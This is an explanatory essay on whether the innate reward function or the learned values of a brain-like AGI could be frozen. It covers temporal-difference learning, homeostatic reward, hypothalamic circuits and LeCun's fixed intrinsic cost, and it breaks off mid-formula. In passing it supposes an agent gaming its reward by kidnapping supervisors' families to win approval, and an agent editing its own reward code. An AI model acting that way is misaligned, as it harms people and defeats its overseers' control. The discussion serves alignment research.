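# Freezing the innate reward function or the learned values of a brain-like agent

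## Brain-like agents and the proposal to freeze part of their values

A brain-like agent is an artificial agent that learns and chooses by the same broad principles as the human brain. Nobody has built one. Researchers picture it as a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and comes to favour whatever has brought it reward. The agent would be "model-based", meaning it would learn how the world works and use that knowledge to compare plans before acting. It would also never stop learning, so its values could change as its knowledge grew. This is why there are proposals to freeze part of its values, which means preventing further learning from changing that part while the rest of the agent keeps learning.

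As of December 2026, the leading AI systems are large language models (LLMs) and agents built on them, and researchers disagree about whether a brain-like design will succeed them. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher supported by the Astera Institute since 2022, expects that it will. In *My AGI safety research*, a review posted on 4 December, Byrnes (2026) attributes human intelligence to a cortex-centred learning algorithm that he calls "different from and more powerful than LLMs". He has updated this view only slightly since the year before. In the previous review of the same name, Byrnes (2025) guessed that LLMs would level off before they reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), but admitted that they had not yet done so. Others expect developers to reach AGI by adding continual learning and better self-direction to LLMs.

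### Learning to like a soup

Suppose a hungry woman eats a lentil soup she has never tasted before, and it gives her pleasure. An inborn rule, her innate reward function, turns signals from her tongue, gut and bloodstream into reward. The rule stays the same from day to day, but its output depends partly on how hungry she is, so the same soup would give her much less pleasure after a large lunch.

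She also learns that the café is on a certain corner, that it shuts at three and that the soup has cumin in it. These facts go into her world model, the learned store of concepts and predictions about how things work. A week later, the smell of cumin or the sight of the corner lifts her mood before she has eaten. That lift comes from the critic, the learned estimate of how much future reward a situation, thought or plan will bring (textbooks also call it the value function). When she plans her Saturday, the soup counts in favour of a trip to that part of town. She now has a preference, a learned liking for an outcome, which she uses when she weighs plans. After a year of weekday lunches there, she walks to the café at noon even when she has already eaten and doesn't want soup. This is a habit, a learned tendency to repeat an action in a situation without considering what its outcome is currently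 worth.

She was born with the reward function and learned the rest. Some later changes to what she has learned are welcome. If the café changes hands and the soup gets worse, the corner stops appealing to her. In this kind of change, called revision, she still wants the same things but has corrected her estimate of where to find them. In drift, her goals change in a way nobody intended, as when she becomes attached to filling her loyalty card and keeps buying soup that she pours away. A designer would like to stop drift and keep revision, but the same learning rule may produce both.

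### The temporal-difference rule

The standard rule for training a critic is temporal-difference learning:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current situation, and V(s) is the critic's estimate of the future reward that will follow from it. The agent receives a reward r as it moves to a new situation, s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the critic's estimate and a revised estimate based on the next step. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap each update closes.

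Suppose the critic's estimate is 1 when the woman smells the soup. She eats a mouthful, which brings a reward of 6, and now has a nearly full bowl in front of her, a situation the critic estimates at 5. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the reward plus the discounted value of the bowl is 6 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.5. The prediction error is 10.5 − 1 = 9.5, and a tenth of that is added to the estimate for the smell, which rises from 1 to 1.95.

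On her next visit she turns the corner and then smells the soup. There is no reward at the corner itself, so r is 0, and the corner's value also starts at 0. But the smell now has a value of 1.95, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1.95 − 0 = 1.755, and the corner's value rises to about 0.18. Over a lifetime, value spreads back in this way from rewards to anything that reliably comes before them.

The reward function enters the rule only through r. If the function is held fixed, the same mouthful in the same state of hunger will always bring a reward of 6, but every V can still change. To freeze the critic, a programmer would set α to zero, and the value of the soup's smell would then stay at 1 however many bowls the woman ate.

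Without reward, on the other hand, the critic has nothing to learn from. If r is always 0 and every estimate starts at 0, every error is also 0, and the agent never comes to value anything. Byrnes, in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, gives the example of MuZero, a program that learned to play board games and Atari. Given a reward function that always returned 0, MuZero would produce random outputs forever and would not "start fighting for justice". Byrnes concludes that all human desires, including compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the innate reward function. These can include values that originally came from reward but have since diverged from it.

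### Two subsystems

Byrnes places the reward function within a division of the brain into two subsystems. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, sorts brain regions by whether they learn from scratch, meaning that their output is useless early in life and becomes useful through experience. The regions that do so form the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. The remainder, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. Byrnes compares its contents, a long list of specific provisions, to the part of a tax program that spells out which form to attach in which state. One provision produces goosebumps in response to cold. Others respond to undernourishment by producing hunger, starting to reward the cortex for getting food, and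 cutting back on fertility and growth.

On this account, a squirrel and a human could have roughly similar learning algorithms and still end up wanting different things, because their steering subsystems reward different things. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, the human brainstem rewards social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts. Similarly, the same machine learning algorithm can become good at chess or at Go, depending on the reward signal and the data.

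The steering subsystem has no direct access to learned concepts such as debt, popularity or soy sauce. The reason is easiest to see in mice, which run from an expanding dark patch overhead because it often means a bird. A mouse's visual cortex may well learn to represent such patches. But which neurons end up doing so depends on the life of that particular mouse, so the genome cannot specify a connection from those neurons to the escape circuit. The inborn reflex needs an inborn detector, and Byrnes points to the superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem that works alongside the visual cortex. Inborn rewards face the same constraint. Much of what feeds them has to have a meaning that does not depend on learning, and this is a large part of why the innate reward function looks like something a designer could hold still. (Byrnes's model does also let some learned predictions in, through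 what he calls Thought Assessors, and they complicate matters.)

A goal such as getting out of debt is therefore not an innate drive. Byrnes describes such explicit goals as the product of a "complicated dance" between innate drives and learned content, so freezing the drives would fix only one of the two things that produce these goals.

The division resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory, in which a newer cortex sits on top of a lizard brain. Byrnes rejects that evolutionary story, arguing that the earliest vertebrates already had simple precursors of both subsystems. There is a more serious dispute over whether the cortex learns from scratch. According to Byrnes's survey of the field, the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly accepts that it does, while most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, would probably disagree and say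 that evolution gave it specialised modules. If the evolutionary psychologists are right, some inborn values may lie outside the hypothalamus and brainstem, and freezing only those regions would miss them.

The reward function is easier to locate in an artificial agent. In a 2025 review, Byrnes imagines future developers who find a slot in their source code labelled "reward function" and do not know what to put in it. They would not have to copy human drives and could instead reward a rising company bank balance. The function would stay the same until someone, or conceivably the agent itself, edited the code. Developers may want to remove part of it later. Byrnes thinks an agent needs an innate curiosity drive early in training, when it knows nothing, and that developers could probably switch the drive off once the agent had learned that looking for information is useful.

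### Two learning algorithms, and a reason to stop one

The case for freezing something other than the reward function starts from a distinction between two learning algorithms. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a brain-like agent as running both all the time. The world-learning algorithm takes in sensory information and finds good plans given what the agent currently knows and wants. The desire-updating algorithm, which is temporal-difference learning or something like it, adjusts what the agent wants in response to reward.

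Learning that the capital of Uganda is Kampala updates a person's world model but doesn't change her desires, whereas trying a new activity and finding it delightful gives her a new desire. The desire-updating algorithm can also remove desires. In depression, things a person used to enjoy may become unpleasant, and she stops wanting to do them. New facts still affect decisions, because decisions depend on expected consequences as well as desires. If the woman learns that the café is closed on Mondays, she stays home that day, but she likes the soup as much as before.

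If both algorithms keep running, they bring the agent's desires closer and closer to the reward function. That would be good if the reward function were exactly right, but Byrnes doubts that anyone can currently write one for human well-being without loopholes that allow specification gaming, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. In his example, the reward function includes approval from human supervisors, and a sufficiently capable agent could earn more approval by kidnapping the supervisors' families. He expects an agent to drift towards such loopholes the longer its desires keep adapting, so he asks whether developers could turn one of the algorithms off. He calls turning off world-learning "out of the question", because the agent needs it to get anything important done. Turning off desire-updating seems "less crazy" to him, particularly if developers did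 it only in certain situations.

What to freeze therefore depends on whether the designer trusts the reward function. A designer who trusts it will want to freeze it and keep the desire updates running, since they pull stray values back towards it. One who distrusts it will see those updates as a danger and want to preserve whatever good values the agent has already learned. Byrnes's 2025 review describes two broad kinds of alignment plan that roughly match these positions, one that designs a better reward function and another that edits the agent's desires directly. He now sees them as points on a spectrum, and he thinks both have severe problems that may or may not have solutions.

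### Learning without an end to training

Developers can freeze an ordinary language model completely. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. After training, people use a copy whose weights no longer change. What a user types affects the reply but not the weights.

A brain has no dividing line between training and use. The processes that teach a person her way around her childhood town later teach her that a café has moved. A brain-like agent would learn in the same way, so a safety team would never have a finished version to examine and approve. An agent that behaved well in every test in March would have learned a lot by September from reading, trying things and reasoning, so the March results would describe a somewhat different agent.

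Freezing the whole agent would restore the dividing line, but it would severely limit what the agent could do. People with severe anterograde amnesia, who cannot form lasting new memories, have a similar limitation. They keep old skills and can follow a conversation, but they cannot build on what they found out yesterday. A frozen agent could likewise keep doing what it already knew how to do, but it could hardly run a research programme, where each month's experiments rely on ideas that nobody had the month before. Its developers might give it a notebook or a very large working memory. To the extent that this worked, the original difficulty would return, because the agent would again be reasoning with ideas that its designers had never examined.

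Pausing the agent now and then for inspection doesn't help much either. Byrnes objects that its world model would contain millions of unlabelled entries, that understanding even one might take careful study, and that a company that kept pausing its agent would lose to a competitor that let its agent run at full speed. So the agent's knowledge has to keep growing, and any freeze must apply to only part of the agent.

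### What could be frozen, and three tests

Leaving the world model aside, there are four candidates.

| Candidate | In the soup example | What a freeze would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Innate reward function | Hot, filling food pleases a hungry person | Any change in the rule that produces reward |
| Critic | The smell and the street corner promise something good | Updates to estimates of future reward |
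| Preferences | The soup counts in favour of a trip into town | New likings, and the loss of old ones |
| Habits | Her feet turn the corner at noon | The strengthening or fading of routines |

The learned candidates for freezing overlap. A preference for the soup may be little more than the critic's estimate applied to an imagined lunch. But the woman who walks to the café with no appetite shows that a habit can persist after the liking that produced it is gone, so freezing one candidate may not keep the others fixed.

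Whether freezing any of them makes sense depends on how separable it is from the rest of the agent. Designers have to be able to locate it, hold it fixed while the rest learns, and rely on it to keep the same meaning as the rest changes.

Researchers already disagree about where the critic is. Byrnes expects a brain-like agent to learn its beliefs and desires in two separate but interconnected structures. He contrasts this with the view of John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, who expects one bigger structure that implicitly contains both. If Wentworth is right, there may be no distinct critic. A single structure could also make it harder to freeze the agent's values. If one set of weights stores both what lentil soup is and how good it is, an update that corrects the agent's knowledge of soup can also change how much the agent likes it, and blocking that change would block the correction.

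The requirement about meaning is easier to overlook, because a component can fail it without changing. Suppose the woman's critic gives a high value to the concept "healthy food", and someone freezes that value. She then studies nutrition, and the concept comes to cover different dishes. The frozen value is the same, but it now leads her to choose different meals. This change in what a learned concept covers is called a concept shift, and an agent that makes discoveries will go through many of them. A rule that responds to blood sugar is much less exposed, because reading doesn't change what a glucose sensor detects.

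The thesis under examination is that only the innate reward function passes all three tests. This is plausible because the function appears to occupy a small and mostly inborn region of the brain, would be a piece of code in an artificial agent, and takes many of its inputs from sensors. The critic, preferences and habits are all learned, and so is what they respond to. But a reward function could pass every test and freezing it could still do little to keep the agent's learned values from changing. In the worked example, a street corner went from worthless to attractive even though the rule behind r never changed.

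## How separate the innate reward circuits are

A designer can freeze the innate reward function only if it is a distinct component. The evidence is mixed on whether the brain has such a component. We first need to know what the function computes to distinguish a change in the function from a change in its inputs.

### Reward as a fall in need

For bodily needs, Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give an explicit answer. They describe the state of the body as a set of quantities, such as glucose level and temperature, each with a set point, which is its ideal level. Drive is the overall distance from those set points:

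D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

H stands for the whole bodily state, h₁ for the present level of the first quantity and h₁* for its set point. The exponents n and m are constants that control how steeply drive rises as the body moves away from its set points. If eating something shifts the state by an amount K, the reward is the drive that the shift removes:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

If we consider only the energy level of the woman in the café, then with n = 4 and m = 2 her drive is the square of her energy deficit. If each mouthful of soup supplies 1 unit of energy and she arrives 3.5 units short, the first mouthful lowers her drive from 12.25 to 6.25, which gives a reward of 6. If she were only 1 unit short, the same mouthful would lower her drive from 1 to 0, for a reward of 1. If she had no deficit after a large lunch, it would push her 1 unit past the set point and raise her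 drive from 0 to 1, for a reward of −1.

Hunger has this effect only because n is larger than m. If the two were equal, drive would rise in proportion to her deficit, and every mouthful would bring the same reward until she reached the set point. The exponents also make one unmet need reduce the reward for meeting another. Suppose she is 3.5 units short of energy and 4 units short of water. A bite of dry bread with as much energy as the mouthful of soup now brings a reward of about 3 instead of 6, because thirst accounts for much of the total distance. Keramati and Gutkin connect this to experiments in which hunger inhibited sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus.

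The rule is the same in all of these cases, and only the bodily state varies. The rule consists of the set points and the exponents, which Keramati and Gutkin treat as products of evolution. It would have changed if the same mouthful in the same bodily state earned a reward of 6 one year and 9 the next.

A fixed rule of this kind also gives behaviour a definite target. Over successive moments the rewards are D₀ − D₁, then D₁ − D₂, and so on. Without discounting, everything in the middle cancels, and the total is the first drive minus the last. An animal that starved for a month and then ate would score as well as one that had eaten all along. With a discount factor γ below 1, the total becomes

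D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

so the behaviour that earns the most reward is also the behaviour that keeps the body closest to its set points, counting near deviations more heavily than distant ones. Keramati and Gutkin prove the equivalence in continuous time.

The separation is less clear in real animals. Dopamine neurons, the midbrain cells that most researchers think broadcast the prediction error, fire as soon as an animal gets unexpected food, well before digestion. Keramati and Gutkin therefore replace K with an estimate based on taste and smell. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then stopped the green key from working and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for some animals and the same amount straight to the stomach for others. Only the first group switched to the yellow key, although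 in related tests water quenched thirst equally well by either route. The link between a taste and its effect on the body may be innate or learned. If it is learned, the reward formula contains a learned quantity.

To account for very palatable food, Keramati and Gutkin add a reward bonus, T, that does not depend on need. Their simulated animals then settle above the set point. If T were 2 for the café's cheesecake, a mouthful with the same energy as the soup would still earn the woman a reward of 1 when she was already full.

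*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, for example, later extended the approach to the appetite for salt. The formula describes what part of an innate reward function might compute, but a good fit to behaviour, or even to dopamine responses, doesn't show that any particular group of neurons calculates D. It also isn't obvious that a rule about set points covers pain or curiosity.

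### Many kinds of cell in a small space

If a long list of inborn rules evolved, circuits to carry them out must have evolved too. As one might expect, those circuits differ from general-purpose learning machinery in one respect.

In 2023 several teams published the first comprehensive cell atlases of the whole mouse brain. They measured which genes were active in individual cells and grouped cells with similar patterns of gene activity. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, for example, sorted about four million cells into 5,322 clusters. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the teams found the greatest variety of neuron types deep in the brain, in regions such as the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain.

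Chen and Macosko (2026) recount in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that the neuroscientist Richard Masland extrapolated from the retina to estimate that the cortex alone might contain as many as 1,000 cell types. The atlases instead showed that different parts of the cortex largely reuse the same types, with modest local variation, and that the same is true within the cerebellum, striatum and hippocampus. But most of the small clusters of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem had types of their own.

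Chen and Macosko, whose laboratories produced one of the atlases, interpret this as the division between a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem can grow by copying existing parts. The cortex of human ancestors doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's in about six million years, which is fast even for copying and would be very fast if new parts had to evolve. Inborn behaviours don't scale that way. Swallowing alone requires a circuit that fires dozens of head muscles in sequence while accounting for breathing, and that circuit is of little use for vomiting or sleep. Because each new behaviour needs new parts, the number of cell types in the steering subsystem rises steeply with the number of neurons.

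The argument supports the claim that this region is largely innate much better than the claim that its reward circuits are separate. A region full of specialised cell types probably owes a lot to the genome, so it is a reasonable place to look for inborn rules. But it also contains circuits for breathing, swallowing, posture and body temperature, and counting cell types doesn't show which neurons help to compute reward. The types are also less distinct than Chen and Macosko's word "bespoke" might suggest. Yao and colleagues found more neuron types in the lower part of the brain than in the upper part, but those in the lower part were more closely related to one another.

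Chen and Macosko are not independent support for Byrnes either, because they credit him with inspiring the two-subsystem idea and thank him for help with the writing. They also draw the boundary a little differently, adding the pallidum, a structure below the cortex, to the hypothalamus and brainstem. The atlases are stronger evidence, though they show where the variety is without showing what it is for.

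### Circuits for hunger and company

Hunger is one of the drives whose circuits researchers have traced furthest. According to the work that Keramati and Gutkin review, the arcuate nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus, responds to hormones that signal the body's reserves. Leptin reflects stored fat, insulin reflects the supply of carbohydrate, and ghrelin rises with hunger. Cells in the arcuate nucleus connect to orexin neurons in the lateral hypothalamus, which excite dopamine neurons. This is close to the route the formula requires, by which a bodily deficit can raise the reward value of food.

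Ghrelin, leptin and insulin can also act on dopamine neurons directly, because those neurons have receptors for all three hormones. Part of the adjustment for hunger may therefore happen in the same cells that broadcast the prediction error. Anyone trying to define the boundary of the reward function for food would have to decide whether to include those receptors.

The need for company has a similar organisation. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, isolated mice and then reunited them with companions. Their paper, *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, describes two groups of neurons in the preoptic hypothalamus, one active during isolation and the other during the burst of socialising after reunion. The mice needed touch to register that others were present. This is consistent with an inborn rule, because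 a response to touch doesn't require a learned concept of a particular cage-mate.

Experiments in rodents have also tied thirst, itch, nausea and the sensation of suffocating to particular cell groups outside the learning areas. In people, as Chen and Macosko note, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has brought on despair, shame and extreme generosity. These human cases are poor evidence for a self-contained component, because the current may spread and because learned ideas about shame, held in the cortex, presumably contribute when a person feels ashamed during stimulation. The animal work does show that some inborn drives have identifiable circuits, and that a researcher can turn up one drive without turning up the rest.

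### Reward and expectation in the same neurons

The temporal-difference rule treats the reward r and the learned value V as separate terms. In the simplest brain that followed the rule, one region would send dopamine neurons a signal for the reward just received, another would send a signal for the expected reward, and the dopamine neurons would subtract the second from the first. A designer could find r by tracing the reward signal back to its source.

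In *Distributed and Mixed Information in Monosynaptic Inputs to Dopamine Neurons*, Tian and colleagues (2016) used a modified rabies virus to label neurons that connect directly to dopamine neurons in mice, then recorded from the labelled cells while the mice learned which cues predicted reward. Some cells carried information only about reward and some only about expectation, but many carried a combination, and no area specialised in either. The cells lay in the striatum, the lateral hypothalamus, the tegmentum and elsewhere, on both sides of the supposed boundary between learning and steering. A study of domestic chicks, *Striatal and Tegmental Neurons Code Critical Signals for Temporal-Difference Learning*, found similar firing patterns, though its result for the tegmentum depended partly on a single neuron.

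Later work from Tian's group complicated this picture. The review *Neural circuitry of reward prediction error* (Watabe-Uchida, Eshel and Uchida, 2017) concluded that dopamine neurons calculate the prediction error themselves and do not simply inherit it from other regions. *Glutamate inputs send prediction error of reward but not negative value* (Amo, Uchida and Watabe-Uchida, 2023) measured the release of glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, onto dopamine neurons. Under the simple scheme, these inputs might carry the reward term, but they carried nearly the whole prediction error.

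The mice had learned that different odours predicted water with different probabilities. Their dopamine neurons received more glutamate when an odour predicted a likely reward, and less when the water itself arrived if the mouse already expected it. When expected water failed to come, glutamate dropped below its baseline. Amo and colleagues then added an earlier odour that predicted the original one. The response to the original odour shrank, as the temporal-difference rule predicts. The signal therefore reflected the mouse's expectations before it reached the dopamine neurons. Glutamate input did not match dopamine activity for unpleasant events, which increased the input but inhibited the neurons.

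The brain could still have a separate reward function. Tian and colleagues found neurons that responded to reward alone, and the mixing could happen downstream of a purer signal. But the recordings rule out an easy way of finding the reward function, because clamping the inputs to dopamine neurons to fix r would also clamp much of the critic.

There may also be more than one r. *Multiple Dopamine Systems* (Watabe-Uchida and Uchida, 2019) describes dopamine neurons that connect to the tail (rear end) of the striatum. These neurons respond to air puffs, loud noises and unfamiliar objects, but hardly at all to water rewards. Mice normally learn to avoid a side of the apparatus where they get an air puff. After experimenters destroyed these neurons, the mice no longer avoided that side, although they still learned to avoid bitter tastes and smaller rewards. This evidence suggests that the brain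 has at least two teaching signals, one for reward and one for threat, so freezing only the first would leave an animal's inborn fears free to change.

### Does experience rewrite the rule?

The innate reward circuits could be fixed even if they are scattered across the brain. In an essay for Asterisk, the neuroscience and AI researcher Adam Marblestone calls the steering subsystem "relatively static", with some plasticity but far less than the cortex. Caribou migration shows how an inborn rule can persist when conditions change. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate has warmed, the plants have started growing earlier, but the caribou still set off at the same time of year.

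Inborn drives change over a lifetime, and puberty brings new ones. Chen and Macosko accept this and add that body fat and social dominance also shift the balance between drives. They compare such shifts to updating a variable in software. A tax program applies different provisions once its user marries, without being rewritten. Similarly, a reward function could include a provision for high testosterone that has no effect until adolescence. The output would then change because an input had changed, as it does with hunger.

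The comparison fits parenthood less well. *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy* (Ammari et al., 2023) examines a group of neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that controls parental behaviour. During pregnancy, oestradiol made these neurons more excitable, and progesterone caused them to grow new connections that lasted. The temporary hormone changes therefore left the circuit physically different. This can still be called a fixed program, in the sense that the genome specifies the remodelling and every healthy mother undergoes something similar. But "freezing" such a program could mean either preserving the genetic instructions and letting the remodelling go ahead, or preserving the circuit as it stood on a particular day. Freezing the circuit in childhood would prevent adult drives from ever appearing.

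Aggression is a harder case. In *Experience-dependent plasticity in an innate social behavior is mediated by hypothalamic LTP* (Stagkourakis et al., 2020), male mice won a series of fights over several days. Winning made most of them more aggressive. It also strengthened the synapses that carry signals from a region near the amygdala to neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus that help control attack. Artificially strengthening those synapses with light increased the effect of winning, and weakening them reduced it. About a quarter of the mice did not become more aggressive. These mice had less testosterone and showed no strengthening of the synapses, but a dose of testosterone produced both the strengthening and the increase in aggression.

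Long-term potentiation, the "LTP" of the title, is the same general kind of change that neuroscientists believe stores memories in the cortex and hippocampus. Finding it in the hypothalamus is therefore evidence against defining the steering subsystem as the part of the brain without such changes. It is less clear evidence against a fixed reward function, because the experiment measured willingness to fight, and the synapses might control attack without affecting how rewarding the mouse finds it. And if the hypothalamus stores only something like a tally of victories, Chen and Macosko's comparison still holds, since the genome could provide for a tally in advance.

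Work from Dayu Lin's laboratory in New York makes it harder to argue that all the learning happens in the inputs to the innate circuits. *The multi-stage plasticity in the aggression circuit underlying the winner effect* (Yan et al., 2024) followed male mice through ten days of winning. The winners became more aggressive at first only towards particular opponents, and later towards mice in general. Incoming connections to the hypothalamic neurons grew stronger throughout, connections among the neurons strengthened for a time, and eventually the neurons themselves became easier to excite. The last change is the hardest to reconcile with that view, because the same input would now produce a larger response.

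*A dedicated hypothalamic oxytocin circuit controls aversive social learning* (Osakada et al., 2024) reports that a single defeat makes a mouse avoid the winner for weeks. Certain hypothalamic neurons barely responded to the aggressor's cues before the fight but responded strongly afterwards. The hypothalamus had acquired a new trigger, which the genome could hardly have specified because it depended on which mouse won.

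Hunger changes an input to the reward function. Puberty and pregnancy also alter circuits, but on a schedule set by evolution. Fights seem to change how some hypothalamic circuits respond to the same events, which is harder to describe as a fixed function with changing inputs. How far this extends to reward is unknown. Fighting and avoidance are the best-studied cases, and nobody has shown that the pleasure of sweetness, for example, depends on this kind of hypothalamic learning. The evidence suggests that the brain's innate reward function is mostly stable but did not evolve to be frozen.

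### A cleaner boundary in code

In an artificial agent, the rule that fills Byrnes's reward function slot is written in code before the agent learns anything. Chen and Macosko give the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Its chess reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and learning strategy did not change that rule. Homeostatic rules also work in code. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses one to train artificial agents with neural networks.

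Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the boundary an explicit part of a design. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed an agent that plans by imagining future states and choosing actions that lead to a low total cost. (Cost is reward with the sign reversed.) The total has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The intrinsic cost (IC) covers pain, hunger and the agent's other basic drives. LeCun specifies that neither learning nor outside interference may alter it, because otherwise the agent's behaviour could collapse or drift. The trainable critic (TC) learns to predict later intrinsic costs from earlier states, using the agent's memory of past states and the intrinsic costs that followed them. This architecture matches the proposal to freeze the innate reward function and let the critic learn.

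LeCun has continued to support the idea. In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, suggested giving AI systems something like a maternal instinct. LeCun replied that developers should hardwire the systems to act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. He compared these hardwired constraints to the instincts and drives of animals.

The immutable part only partly determines the total cost. In the 2022 design, both IC and TC are weighted sums of smaller terms, and another module, the configurator, adjusts the weights so that the agent can focus on different goals at different times. An agent could give its pain term little weight while planning, even if the term itself never changed. Freezing the agent's basic values would therefore require limits on the weights as well as the terms. The terms are also computed from a learned perception system's description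 of the world, so fixing the cost function would not guarantee the same response to the same event.

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, September 2026) separates drive from reasoning but lets the drive adapt. It borrows Freud's terms for the two components. The "ego" is a general reasoner, such as a language model, that works out how to get things done. The "id" decides whether the agent should continue what it is doing, stop or change course. It fills the role of LeCun's immutable cost, but it keeps adapting after deployment. Hard constraints and limits on authority stay outside the id, so adaptation can't change them.

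Shkolnikov has not built the combined system, but he has tested a controller with only twenty parameters that steered a simulated body around a virtual dish. Each controller had a limited lifetime, which ran down twenty times more slowly near food. When one expired, a slightly altered copy of a surviving controller took over its body. No controller received a reward or an instruction to find food, but those that stayed near it lasted longer and left more descendants.

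After populations had evolved useful steering, Shkolnikov reversed the left and right signals from the food sensor. Frozen populations, which could no longer change, steered the wrong way and spent less than 1% of their time near food. Adaptive populations, which could still change, recovered in all three runs. When he instead moved the food to a different source, the adaptive populations spent 54% to 80% of their time near it, and the frozen ones 17% to 43%.

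Shkolnikov takes this as a reason to keep the drive adaptive, but what he froze in these populations was the evolved link between sensor and movement, which is closer to a habit than to an innate reward function. The rule that linked food to survival stayed the same whenever he reversed the sensor or moved the food. The results are therefore compatible with LeCun's design, in which the basic rule is fixed and everything built on it can adapt. They also show a risk in that design, because a fixed rule can favour behaviour that its author did not intend. In the first version of the dish, the controllers ignored their sensors and pushed steadily backwards, which happened to hold the body just inside the feeding zone.

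The boundary is cleaner in code than in brain tissue. A program can store its reward rule in one file and its learned weights in another, and make the first read-only. The training procedure changes only the numbers its programmers specify. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can show whether even one character of the rule has changed. A conventional program also keeps the reward in its own variable before the subtraction that gives the prediction error, so an engineer can read r without disentangling it from V. In the brain, a synapse takes part in a computation and is also what learning alters, hormones reach every cell that has a receptor for them, and there is no master copy for comparison.

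How much these advantages help depends on what the rule has to detect. AlphaZero's rule can determine the result of a game directly from the board. A household robot rewarded for keeping an elderly man comfortable would need some way to recognise comfort. If its programmers used a neural network for that, they would have to decide whether the network belonged to the reward function or to the part of the robot that keeps learning.

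## Learned signals that feed the innate reward function

No sensor measures whether an elderly man is comfortable, so the robot's programmers might use a neural network instead. Human social life posed a similar problem for evolution. In his essay for Asterisk, Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel shame, largely because the steering subsystem would generate a negative reward. But the hypothalamus and brainstem contain no concept of a scientist or of admiration.

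This is a version of the symbol grounding problem, a term from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Byrnes gives another example in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, where an acquaintance, Rita, says something about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. A pattern of firing in his cortex represents the remark, and that pattern has to reach an inborn circuit for an inborn drive to make the remark hurt. As with the mouse's visual cortex, the genome can't specify the connection in advance. If the brain learns the connection instead, its learning algorithm needs some signal that marks when an insult has occurred.

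Byrnes thinks people probably have an inborn drive to be admired, rather than just learning that a good reputation brings benefits. Children want admiration from a very young age, even when it does nothing else for them. Byrnes would also be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure government official did, even if the official could do more to help him. These are everyday observations, and adults could have learned to care about film stars. Still, the observations make an inborn drive plausible enough that its mechanism needs explaining.

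### How a Thought Assessor works

Byrnes's proposed mechanism is the Thought Assessor, a learned predictor that reads the world model and forecasts one signal of the steering subsystem. His best-developed example is laughter. In *A Theory of Laughter*, he argues that it evolved as a play signal, like a dog's play bow, which keeps a play fight from turning into a real one. He proposes an inborn rule that produces laughter when the steering subsystem has some evidence that the stakes are high and stronger evidence that they are low. If a is the first kind of evidence and b the second, a simplified version of the rule is:

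laugh if 0 < a < b

When a father tickles his daughter, the sudden touch on a vulnerable part of her body supplies *a*, and her sense of being safe with him supplies *b*. If he tickles too hard, *a* exceeds *b* and she pushes his hand away.

Years later she laughs at a friend's story about a disastrous job interview, although nobody has touched her. On Byrnes's account, the story reaches the inborn rule in four steps:

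1. From birth, certain raw sensations, such as a sudden touch or an unexpected noise, trigger physiological arousal. Her heart speeds up and she becomes alert.
2. A Thought Assessor, probably a small cluster of neurons in the striatum or amygdala, receives connections from many parts of her world model. It forecasts her arousal a fraction of a second ahead.
3. The steering subsystem sends back the arousal that actually occurred. Any gap between the two alters the assessor's connections, strengthening those that improved the forecast and weakening the rest. Over the years, embarrassment, confusion and broken taboos come to predict arousal.
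4. The forecast travels to the steering subsystem along a route that the genome does specify. There it counts as evidence of high stakes, just as a touch on the neck does.

The steering subsystem receives only a number, not the concept of a job interview. The number has an inborn meaning because it is a forecast of an inborn reaction. Marblestone suggests there may be hundreds or thousands of these assessors, for reactions such as goosebumps, crying and running from a predator. In Byrnes's model, the critic is the assessor that forecasts how good or bad a thought is overall.

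The same mechanism could explain why jokes become less funny with repetition. In the comments on *A Theory of Laughter*, Byrnes compares a familiar joke to his leashed dog, which the rabbits near his house no longer hide from. Each harmless encounter lowers the forecast of arousal. A joke might at first produce a = 0.3 and b = 0.6, which is enough for a laugh. By the twentieth telling, the learned input a might have fallen to 0, so the joke would no longer produce a laugh or its pleasure, even though the rule for laughter is unchanged.

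### The effective reward

A formula can separate the frozen part of such a reward from the part that learns:

R(s) = H(x, A(z))

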